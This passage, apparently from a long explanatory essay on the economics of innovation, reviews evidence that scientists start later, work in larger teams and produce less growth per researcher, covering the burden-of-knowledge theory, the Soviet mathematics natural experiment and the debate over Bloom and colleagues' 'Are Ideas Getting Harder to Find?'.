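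Prize committees might also have come to prefer distinguished careers to single discoveries, which would make laureates look older at their achievements. The almanacs provide a check because they list each year's notable inventions, and their compilers had no obvious reason to favour long careers. The almanac data show a similar delay at the start of careers, although the estimate for these inventors alone is too imprecise to rely on by itself. A growing preference for lifetime achievement should also have shifted innovation potential towards the end of careers, but the main estimates show no such shift.

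The burden of knowledge explains more of the pattern than any of these other explanations, mainly because it can account for both physics and the narrowing of expertise. How much of the eight years it accounts for is still unknown.

### Has the rise continued?

Among laureates it continued at least into the last part of the twentieth century. Jones and Weinberg compared the average age at prize-winning work done before 1905 with work done after 1985:

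| | Before 1905 | After 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The later averages have margins of error of five or six years either way, and they may change as committees honour more of the period's work. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* reports that laureates wait about 17 years for recognition on average. Jones and Weinberg's prize data end in 2008, so the later group contains only discoveries that won unusually fast. If committees recognise established scientists sooner, the group's average age is too high. But older scientists are also more likely to die before winning, which would make it too low.

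The average age at which American biomedical researchers received their first R01, the NIH's standard research grant, rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016, according to Nintil's *age and science*. Clancy's *age and the impact of innovations* reports that the age at first NIH grant kept rising through 2020. The rise was much smaller than some people had feared. Models based on the earlier figures had predicted an average of 48 or even 54 by 2016.

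Most evidence on starting ages outside the United States comes from the laureates. When Jones included people from all countries, using American population figures as a stand-in, the age at which active careers began rose by about 5.3 years over the century instead of eight. Canadian data cover the whole academic workforce. The average age of professors there rose from 42 in 1976 to 49 in 1998, then levelled off. That average can rise because universities hire fewer people, even if new hires are no older than before.

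### Do scientists do different work as they age?

If older scientists do a different kind of research, an ageing workforce could change science even without scientists starting later. In May 2026 the journal *Science* published a study by Haochuan Cui, Lingfei Wu and others that followed the careers of 12.5 million scientists. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, scientists' papers become more novel over a career, meaning that they cite older work in new combinations. The papers also become less disruptive, meaning that later researchers are less likely to cite them without also citing older work. The study measures disruption with a form of the CD index, which runs from -1 (least disruptive) to 1 (most disruptive).

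Scientists also grow attached to what they read when young. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared about two years before the scientist's first publication. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, found that the average age of a scientist's references rises from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. Fields with more long-serving scientists also take up new topics more slowly. The ageing tended to come before the slowdown, which makes it a plausible cause but doesn't prove that it is one.

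Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the conclusion about disruption. In the data behind the *Science* study, Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5% and 56%. The share is 26.9% in China, where scientists have had careers of similar length. Because Iraq is not considered the world leader in scientific breakthroughs, they suspect that the index reflects local citing habits.

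They also dispute the claim that American science turned to older literature because the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. The difference from Britain in the age of references is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounts to about three or four months. References have been getting older around the world for a century, with or without mandatory retirement.

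The country comparison is a strong reason to distrust the index for comparing nations, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding on individual careers, which other measures partly support. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) retested that finding with alternative citation indices, which also declined with academic age, though less steeply than the disruption measures. The ageing of references doesn't depend on the index.

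These studies don't measure what scientists lose by starting later, because they count age from the first publication. Someone who begins at 31 and someone who begins at 23 both start at zero. The late starter may be just as original as the early one and only have fewer working years left. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) likewise defines beginners by their publication record, and finds that teams with a larger share of first-time authors tend to write more disruptive papers. This is consistent with newcomers needing years of training before they can do anything new, since a first-time author may have studied for a decade and may have senior colleagues on the team.

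The number of fields a scientist works in over a career also seems to matter. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. Each time Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, doubled his number of papers, his number of fields grew by about 65%. For a specialist physicist in the study, it grew by about 17%. Among some 87,000 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with career age for both generalists and specialists, but generalists late in their careers were about as likely to write one as specialists early in theirs.

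These results rely on the disputed index, and wide-ranging scientists may differ from specialists in talent or temperament. The study's count of generalists does not depend on that index. Generalists' share of people entering science fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined, most sharply in the natural sciences. Over the same period, the entrants who became laureates spent longer in training.

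## Why have research teams grown?

If inventors master a smaller part of their field than their predecessors did, they need more colleagues to supply the rest. Research teams have grown almost everywhere anyone has measured them, as the burden of knowledge theory predicts. But researchers also work together for other reasons, some unrelated to how much there is to learn.

According to Jones, the average number of inventors per US patent rose 35%, from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s. It rose in all 36 technological categories and for both foreign and American inventions, though faster for the American ones.

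Academic papers show the trend over a longer period. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi published a count based on 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) reports that the count showed larger teams in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science, and 24 of 27 fields of the arts and humanities. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, and about 90% of papers in those fields now have more than one author. Team size grew much less in the humanities, where single authors still wrote over 90% of papers.

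### Narrower expertise

Jones tested whether inventors were also specialising by checking whether people who patented alone switched between 414 technological classes from one patent to the next. The chance of a switch dropped by about three percentage points per decade. Jones describes this as a 6% fall, which implies that roughly half of these inventors switched at the start. The chance fell in 34 of the 36 broader categories, but the fall was statistically significant in only 20.

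He left out teams because the patent office classifies patents rather than inventors. A chemist who joins two engineers may appear to have moved into engineering when she has only done the chemistry. So even as inventors specialise, working in larger teams could make them seem to change field as often as before.

The records also end in 1999, which by itself would make later inventors look more specialised. Someone who patented in 1975 had 24 years to file again, while someone who patented in 1997 had two, and people who wait longer between patents are more likely to switch fields. Jones therefore compared only patents filed within three years of each other, which ends the series in 1993 and leaves out slower inventors.

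Growth in team size alone can't show that the knowledge frontier has moved further away. Suppose inventing in some field takes 60 units of knowledge and each inventor learns 30, so they work in pairs. Then email makes it easy to work with strangers, and inventors can learn 15 units each and work in fours. Teams have doubled in size and expertise has narrowed, but inventing still takes 60 units of knowledge, and each inventor finishes studying sooner.

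Suppose instead that inventors study for longer and learn 36 units each, but still master only a quarter of the field. The field must then contain 144 units, and inventors again work in teams of four. Training got longer in this example, whereas it got shorter in the one with email. The inventors Jones studied were getting older at their first patent, so their history looks more like this example.

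If inventors study longer but master a smaller share of their field, the field must be deeper, even if they specialised because of email. But this assumes that the extra study added knowledge and not just credentials, and staying in one patent class is only a rough sign of mastering a smaller share of a field. Even if the field is deeper, that may not be why teams grew.

### Email, equipment, credit and careers

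The reason teams have grown matters for how funders should judge grant applications. Agrawal and colleagues describe a proposal by Jones that groups of specialists should judge them instead of individuals, because no individual knows enough any more. This makes sense if scientists formed teams because the stock of knowledge grew. But if they team up to share equipment, such as a particle accelerator, one reviewer can judge an application as well as before, because reviewing it doesn't require the equipment.

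Shared equipment surely explains some of the growth of teams in physics, but it can't explain much in mathematics, where the share of papers with several authors rose from 19% to 57% and the average team grew from 1.22 to 1.84 people. Social scientists rarely need expensive machines either, yet teams wrote 51.5% of their papers in 2000, up from 17.5% in 1955.

Cheaper communication and travel are harder to dismiss as a cause, because they reached every field. Jones cites work by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton suggesting that coauthorship has grown steadily since the early twentieth century, so email can't have started the trend. Telephones and air travel may have helped before email did.

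Citations are a less direct clue, but they suggest that collaboration became more useful as well as easier. If it had only become easier, researchers would have taken on collaborations that previously weren't worth the trouble, and the average advantage of a team paper over a solo paper should have shrunk. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found that it grew. In science and engineering, a paper with two authors received 1.30 times as many citations as a solo paper in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. This isn't proof, because the best researchers may have moved into teams over the same period, and two authors can promote a paper to more people than one can.

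Authorship customs have changed too. A technician or student whom a scientist would once have thanked in the acknowledgements may now be a coauthor, so the number of authors can rise even when the same people do the same work. This is a serious problem for measuring team size in biomedicine and high-energy physics, where author lists can be enormous. It is probably a smaller problem for patents, because the law defines who counts as an inventor. But teams also grew in fields with very different customs about credit.

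Pressure to publish gives academics a reason to coauthor, because splitting their time across more papers lowers the risk of publishing nothing. If journals accept half of all papers, a researcher who writes two a year on her own has a 25% chance of publishing nothing that year. If she instead does half the work on four papers, with one coauthor on each, the chance falls to about 6%. Company inventors have less to gain from this, since their jobs don't usually depend on publishing regularly, but their teams grew too.

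The rising number of researchers is unlikely to be the main reason teams have grown. Having more researchers allows a finer division of labour, even in a field where they have no more to learn than before. But Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found that teamwork grew nearly as fast in fields where the number of researchers had grown slowly.

None of the rival explanations fits every case, but that doesn't mean the burden of knowledge explains the rest. Teams may be larger in one field because of its machines and in another because of its promotion rules. These changes also happened while knowledge was accumulating, so long-term trends can't separate their effects from those of the burden of knowledge. A better test would use a case where new knowledge arrived suddenly, and in some fields more than others.

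### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

A large body of Soviet mathematics became available to mathematicians elsewhere around 1990, when government restrictions ended. The Soviet Union was a world power in mathematics, but it had barred most scholars from travelling or publishing abroad and kept much of their research secret, and few foreigners could read Russian. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A newly arrived colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

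Agrawal and colleagues used the event to test whether teams grow when the frontier of knowledge advances. They relied on a ranking by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who had ordered 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They mainly compared the top three subfields (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras). They removed every paper with a Soviet author, because the new freedom to work with Soviet colleagues could have enlarged teams by itself. That left 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010.

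| Average authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields where Soviet mathematics was strongest | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Subfields where it was weakest | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, but about 8% more in subfields with more Soviet work to absorb (1.33 / 1.23 ≈ 1.08). A regression that controls for lasting differences between subfields and for changes common to all of them also gives 8%.

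The timing fits the burden of knowledge explanation, since the gap between the groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen. There is no obvious reason why email would have reached Fourier analysts but not geometers, or why it would have done so just after the Iron Curtain fell. The gap took about eight years to become statistically significant and kept widening for the remaining twelve. A slow response is plausible if the burden works through education, since mathematicians who were already established in 1990 had finished theirs. But over so many years, other changes could also have widened the gap.

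Mathematicians in the Soviet-heavy subfields used the new material. In a sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, their citations to Soviet journals rose by about 0.4 more per paper than in the other group. They also worked on a narrower range of topics. The number of mathematical topics an author had published on in the previous five years fell by about 7% more in the Soviet-heavy subfields, and by 6% more among authors five years into their careers. The difference shrinks to about 1% when the comparison follows the same individuals over time, so most of the narrowing seems to come from changes in who was publishing, not from individuals narrowing their own work.

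The strongest competing explanation is that Soviet mathematicians came to America and Europe along with their research and competed for jobs and journal space, and locals may have teamed up to reduce their risk. To avoid this problem, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals based in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. Teams in the Soviet-heavy subfields grew about 7% more there. Foreigners can publish in Japanese journals, but the effect was, if anything, larger in the journals too obscure to have an international ranking. In a later version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis also found that the effect in countries outside the United States was not correlated with the number of Soviet scholars living there.

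The result rests on 133,497 papers, but the main comparison has only six subfields, so anything peculiar to one of them could affect it greatly. The effect falls to about 5% when the 2013 version compares the top three subfields with all the others, and to about 4% when it compares the top ten. When the ranking is treated as a continuous scale, the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero, though it remains significant in the Japanese journals.

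The study shows fairly well that a jump in available knowledge can make teams grow, but it is much weaker evidence of how far knowledge explains the general trend. Agrawal and colleagues divide their 8% by the 33% growth in the Soviet-heavy subfields and get 24%, so the release accounts for about a quarter of the growth there. Some of the rest may also come from accumulating knowledge, since mathematics outside the Soviet Union was advancing too. But they don't call 24% a minimum, because the estimate rests on too many other assumptions. People may absorb knowledge more easily when it grows gradually than when it arrives suddenly, and the share could be lower in fields that depend on costly instruments.

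Larger teams also don't show that discovery became harder. Soviet results gave Diaconis a way into a problem he had failed to solve alone. Two mathematicians who combine Soviet and Western methods might prove things neither could have proved in 1985. In that case, the extra coauthor partly reflects the burden of having more to know and partly a new opportunity, and counting authors can't separate the two.

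### What teams gain and what they lose

Team papers attract more citations than solo papers, but not in proportion to the number of authors. In the 1990s, two-author papers received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author, up from 0.65 in the 1950s. If each author spends as much time on a joint paper as on a solo one, pairs still received fewer citations for their time than solo authors, but the gap was narrowing. If coauthors spend less time on joint papers, pairs may already have been ahead.

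Teams have also overtaken solo authors in producing the most heavily cited papers. In the 1950s, a solo paper in science or engineering was more likely than a team paper to be among them. By about 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least a thousand citations.

A heavily cited paper may refine an existing line of work without starting a new one. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It used a form of the CD index and found that disruptiveness declines as teams grow. Small teams tend to build on older, less popular ideas, while large teams build on recent, popular ones and get attention that often fades quickly.

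Wu and colleagues found that the same person's work became less disruptive as the number of coauthors rose, The Scientist reports. So the pattern is probably not due to original people preferring small teams, but it could still be due to small and large teams taking on different types of project. A physicist may try out a strange idea with one friend and join two hundred colleagues to measure a known particle more precisely. The measurement would not be disruptive even if a much smaller team made it. The finding also depends on whether the index measures innovation at all, which is disputed.

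In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans says funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, unconnected efforts, expecting most to fail. If the burden of knowledge is heavy, that strategy has a limit, because some problems will need more expertise than a small team of specialists has.

A small team could cover more fields if its members had broader knowledge, but scientists with broad knowledge are becoming less common. Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, sorted the papers of 2.3 million scientists into 292 fields and called a scientist a generalist if no field accounted for half of their papers. Generalists made up about 55% of scientists in the 1960s and 40% in the 2010s. Among scientists with long enough records, 82% remained either generalists or specialists throughout, so the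 decline seems to come mainly from new scientists replacing old ones.

The measure uses only papers on which the scientist was first author. Like Jones's restriction to solo inventors, this avoids crediting people with their colleagues' fields. But it counts a scientist who leads work in one field and contributes to papers in five others as a specialist, and larger teams make such careers easier. Risha and colleagues also cite earlier research by Zeng and others that reported scientists switching topics more often over time. The two findings are compatible if scientists move around more within a field and leave it less, but whether scientists have become narrower depends on how finely one divides up science.

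Teams of generalists seem to combine fields better than teams of specialists. Risha and colleagues compared all-generalist teams with all-specialist teams in interdisciplinary work. As the number of fields in a team rose from three to ten, the specialists' chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3%, while the generalists' chance held steady. Generalist teams had 31% higher odds than specialist teams of writing such a paper, after adjusting for team size, year and career age.

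Specialists with complementary skills can also extend their reach by dividing up the work, according to a 2021 review by Jones of teams in economics, cited by Risha and colleagues. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2017), in *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, argue that researchers disagree about whether specialists or generalists are more creative partly because the answer depends on how fast a field is changing.

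Risha and colleagues want science policy to encourage individual researchers to broaden their expertise. If Jones's theory is right, that would take a lot of extra study, because people specialised to avoid having to learn more. The generalists in the data managed to publish across several fields anyway, and they may be unusually quick learners. Average students trained the same way might need several more years of study, or might learn a little about many fields without reaching the frontier of any.

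## Does the same research effort now buy less progress?

Later starts and larger teams suggest that progress takes more research than it used to, but they don't measure how much more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it for computer chips, crops, diseases, American companies and the whole US economy. They found steep falls in research productivity almost everywhere. (The Jones here is Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones, who developed the burden of knowledge theory.)

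### Progress divided by effort

Bloom and colleagues start from an equation common in models of economic growth:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

The growth rate is a percentage, so an "idea" in this equation means something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They call this definition convenient and concede that a more accurate title for the paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

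"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. In Clancy's example, a scientist's inflation-adjusted salary rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's research budget grows from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing budget by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the budget goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500 researchers.

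The industry's research spending has quadrupled when adjusted only for inflation. Bloom and colleagues instead divide spending by wages, which converts it into a number of researchers. This lets them directly test growth models' prediction that the same number of researchers can keep improving technology by the same percentage every year, because their equipment gets better as the economy grows.

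It also partly accounts for differences in talent. If a laboratory expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, its measured effort rises by less than its headcount. This adjustment is imperfect, partly because more people now go to college, which may have lowered the average graduate's ability. If so, graduate incomes have risen more slowly than the pay of researchers of constant quality, and the measure overstates the growth in effort. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculations with wages growing one percentage point faster each year and found smaller but still large declines.

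### Computer chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, that is growth of about 35% a year (ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35). Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures semiconductor research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers from around the world, then dividing by wages. For conglomerates such as IBM, it uses patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. By this measure, effort in 2014 was about 18 times its 1971 level.

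| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip density | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of effort | 35 | 1.9 |

Productivity therefore fell 18-fold in 43 years. On average, it halved every 10.3 years, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

The size of the fall depends on which research is included. Counting each firm's research only in proportion to its semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold fall, and a broader measure gives a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

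Chip designers also work on goals other than density, such as saving energy. Clancy reports that Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, thinks progress across all these goals is still robust. According to the appendix, research productivity still fell by about 4.5% a year from 1975 to 2011 when output is measured more broadly, by total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry.

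### Crops and diseases

Crops are good for long comparisons because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Bloom and colleagues compared growth in yield per acre with two measures of research effort. The narrow measure covers breeding and genetic modification, and the broad one adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. The table shows the changes from 1969 to 2009.

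| Crop | Effort, narrow count | Productivity, narrow count | Effort, broad count | Productivity, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

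For corn, research productivity fell further than research effort rose because yield growth dropped by more than half. Cotton is the exception, as its yields grew faster at the end of the period than at the start, and research productivity rose on the broad count of research effort.

Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of medical research as the years of life saved by lower death rates per research publication. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. The size of the decline depends on which publications are counted. From 1975 to 2006, productivity fell by a factor of 4.8 per clinical trial but only 1.2 per publication of any kind. Productivity also rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research on a problem can become easier before it becomes harder.

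### Companies and the whole economy

Hand-picked technologies and diseases might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded American firms. Among 469 firms with data spanning three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and sales growth per effective researcher fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity also fell when they measured growth in market value, employment or sales per worker instead of sales. About 12% of the firms became more productive at research.

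Sales growth is a crude measure of innovation. A firm's sales can jump because it enters a new country, and their growth usually slows as a young company matures, regardless of its research. The main sample also excludes decades in which a firm's sales shrank, though including them with growth set to 1% still gives a 7.9-fold fall in research productivity. Publicly traded firms also aren't representative of all firms, but Census records allow a broader test.

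Bloom and colleagues compared growth in total factor productivity across the whole economy with spending on research and other intellectual property, including software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity, the growth per unit of effort, fell 41-fold. Research productivity therefore halved every 13 years, or about every 16 or 17 years with the alternative wage adjustments in the paper's appendix.

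### Costlier growth and slower growth

Research productivity, which is growth in total factor productivity divided by research effort, fell 41-fold. Effort rose 23-fold, so growth itself fell by a factor of about 1.8 (41 / 23), or less than half. Each percentage point of growth therefore took 41 times as much research.

Bloom and colleagues assume that chip density grew at a constant rate, so their figures for chips show no slowdown. Their paper therefore mainly shows that constant growth needs ever more research effort. It is much weaker evidence that growth is slowing, and they take no position on whether the slow growth of recent years is temporary.

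To compare fields, they calculate how far research productivity falls for each 1% improvement in the technology, a number they call β:

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of the technology

β is about 0.2 (7 / 35) for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore took only about 15% more research effort than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Each doubling of the economy's total factor productivity raises the research needed to sustain the same percentage growth roughly tenfold (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6). Chips thus have unusually mild diminishing returns, even though their research productivity shows one of the steepest yearly falls. It fell quickly because the technology advanced so fast, and firms kept paying for more research because better chips were so valuable.

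The same equation gives the condition for steady growth:

growth of technology = growth of research effort / β

As in Benjamin Jones's model, percentage growth falls towards zero if research effort stops growing. Over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, US research effort doubled about every 16 years, but research productivity halved about every 13 years, so growth slowed. They suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early twenty-first century, but they don't test this.

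### Why expect a constant percentage?

When the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) agreed in *Should-Read* that ideas are getting harder to find under the paper's definition, but asked why that definition should be the benchmark. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, illustrates the problem with this definition in *Draft for comment*. If a company doubles its sales team every year and each person keeps selling $1 million, sales grow by 100% a year. Growth divided by the number of salespeople halves every year, although nobody has become worse at selling.

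For chips, the answer depends on how progress is measured. Measured by percentage growth in the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) count the transistors added instead, and calculate that the number on a chip was growing about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing that by the 18-fold rise in research effort gives a roughly 64,000-fold rise in productivity from the same data. Counting transistors exaggerates the gain, though, since one more transistor matters far less on a chip that already has a billion.

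Bloom and colleagues used percentages because they were testing a theory about percentage growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, which later earned him a Nobel Prize, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that American research had expanded enormously without any such acceleration in growth. Other economists replied that the number of products might have grown too, leaving the same number of researchers per product. The studies of chips and crops count strongly against that reply, because research effort rose within single products. Romer said in 2018 that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

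In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, published in What's New Under the Sun, Clancy considers the objection that measuring progress by percentage growth can make innovation look harder when it isn't. If a culinary scientist invents one recipe a year, that is 10% growth when there are ten recipes but 1% when there are a hundred, even though inventing has not become harder. Clancy replies that growth models allow for this. They assume that the same real resources yield the same number of recipes, and that each scientist has better resources as the economy grows. A scientist whose kitchen keeps improving should therefore invent more recipes each year, enough under plausible assumptions to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

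That reply defends the test of the theory, but it doesn't show that ideas in the everyday sense have become scarcer. A better reason to think research has become harder is that most of the results outside computing hold even when progress is measured in absolute amounts instead of percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues themselves say that crop yields have grown by a roughly constant number of bushels or pounds a year. Effort on corn rose between 5-fold and 23-fold, so the bushels gained per researcher fell by about the same factor. They also say that US total factor productivity has grown in a straight line since 1950, while research effort multiplied. Using absolute amounts reverses the result for chips, but progress per researcher still declines substantially for corn, soybeans and the whole economy.

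### Guzey's other criticisms

Guzey and colleagues accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the definition of an idea from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the percentage increase in chip density and crop yields, but by the number of years added to life expectancy. They chose years because life expectancy has historically risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that if economists choose whichever measure makes past progress look steady, research productivity must appear to fall whenever research effort rises.

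This criticism is fair for the medical results. Guzey and colleagues suggest that each extra year of life may take more ideas than the last, because the risk of dying climbs so steeply with age. On one version of that assumption, medical research became about 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006. The criticism doesn't work for crops, where Bloom and colleagues used percentages although yields rose in a straight line.

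Guzey and colleagues also try to reverse the 18-fold figure for chips in four steps:

| Adjustment | Remaining rise in effort |
|---|---|
| Count only semiconductor research | 8-fold |
| Assume half of that now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| Assume the average researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, because top talent moved to software | none |
| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard | effort halves |

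Only the first adjustment comes from data, and Bloom and colleagues had already reported it. The last concerns why research became less productive, so it can't show that productivity didn't fall. The talent adjustment is more interesting because pay may be a poor guide to ability. In 1976, Steve Wozniak earned about $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard while designing Apple's first computer in his spare time. The average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516. Still, a fourfold drop in the ability of a whole industry's researchers is a lot to assume. Guzey and colleagues call it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant, and present the exercise only as a test of the figure's robustness.

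What's New Under the Sun tests the objection by working out how far chip research would need to have shifted away from density to be as productive as ever. The share devoted to density would need to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Some shift towards other goals is likely, but one that large is hard to believe.

The criticism of total factor productivity is stronger. Guzey and colleagues point out that the US figure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields grew by 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. The statistics also leave out most of Wikipedia's value because it is free, but they include the fall in sales of the printed encyclopedias it replaced.

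The 41-fold figure measures innovation imprecisely, but the error would have to be enormous to remove the decline. If technology grew by 1.5% a year at the start and research productivity stayed constant, a 23-fold rise in effort would have raised growth to about 35% a year by the end. The internet may be worth far more than it adds to national income, but it is hard to see how it could hide so much growth.

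Guzey and colleagues also argue that progress comes largely from new kinds of product, which studies of old products miss. For example, a study of horse breeding could find that faster horses were getting harder to breed, but it would miss the invention of the car. Bloom and colleagues agree that individual products can't settle the question, and rely on whole-economy figures to cover new ones. But those figures are the least reliable of the measurements, and the reliable ones, for chips and crops, exclude new products.

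### More researchers and better tools

Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find, but he argues that progress need not slow because people also get better at finding them. They can put more researchers to work and give them better tools, such as search engines and space telescopes. If the growing difficulty were the only force, he argues, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when none of the easy discoveries had been made. Instead, growth has sped up over thousands of years. In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* (2023), he expects improvements in research to keep outpacing the growing difficulty in the long run, and says that the balance between the two explains only part of the slower growth of the past fifty years.

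More researchers and better tools affect Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity differently. Hiring researchers adds to effort, so it can sustain growth while productivity falls. A telescope that lets the same astronomers find more should raise productivity, apart from what it costs to buy. Scientists acquired many such tools over the twentieth century, but measured productivity still fell, and growth continued because effort rose. The tools therefore did not fully offset whatever was making research less productive.

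Research effort can't keep rising this fast forever. In the US it grew by 4.3% a year, partly because a growing share of people and money went into it, and that share can't exceed 100%. Crawford agrees that population will eventually limit the number of researchers. For growth to continue at the same rate after that, tools would have to improve research much more than they did in the period Bloom and colleagues studied.

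### Counting great innovations

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a much simpler count and got a more alarming result. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The curve he fitted peaked in 1873, and he projected that by 2024 innovation per person would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, calls the list subjective, because it depends on what its compilers thought important. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, and recent discoveries may be missing because nobody yet knows that they matter. Dividing by world population is also a problem, because much of the growth was in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research. The total number of innovations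 was higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Huebner's second measure, US patents per American, avoids the population problem and peaks in 1916, but it rose again in the 1990s.

### How much could the burden of knowledge explain?

Benjamin Jones estimates that later starts account for nearly half of the decline in what each researcher contributes, but the decline he measures is a threefold fall in absolute gains. Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall. Jones estimates that later starts reduce researchers' lifetime potential by 30%, and accounting for that would reduce the 41-fold fall only to about 29-fold.

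Even that may overstate the effect of later starts, because research spending mostly excludes spending on students. Someone who starts research at 31 instead of 23 does fewer years of it, but total spending on their research is lower too. Later starts reduce productivity on this measure only if the lost years would have been more productive than the remaining ones.

Larger teams should have more effect, because every member draws a salary. The number of authors on the average science or engineering paper rose about 1.8-fold between 1955 and 2000. If each author spent as much time on a paper as before and the papers were worth no more, output per researcher fell by the same factor. A halving every 13 years is an 11-fold fall over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving counts equally, larger teams would account for about a quarter of the decline. The estimate is generous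 because teams also grew for other reasons, but it leaves out any ideas that specialists miss because they know less outside their own area.

Much of the remaining decline may come from measuring progress in percentages. When growth is steady, percentage growth per researcher halves each time the research workforce doubles, even if knowledge gets no deeper. Research effort in the United States grew at 4.3% a year, a rate at which growth per researcher would halve about every 16 years.

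## Do firms' records show that ideas are harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues measured growth per unit of research effort, not the number of ideas, and inferred from its steep fall that ideas had become harder to find. Their inference relies on more ideas always bringing proportionally more growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds, which farmers don't plant because they haven't heard of the seeds or don't want the risk. Yields would stall even though the research was going well.

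Two papers have since examined the question using confidential US Census Bureau records on American firms. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) studies firms' patents, and *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) studies the productivity of manufacturing plants. Both conclude that research inside firms works at least as well as it did in the 1970s.

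### Patents per research dollar

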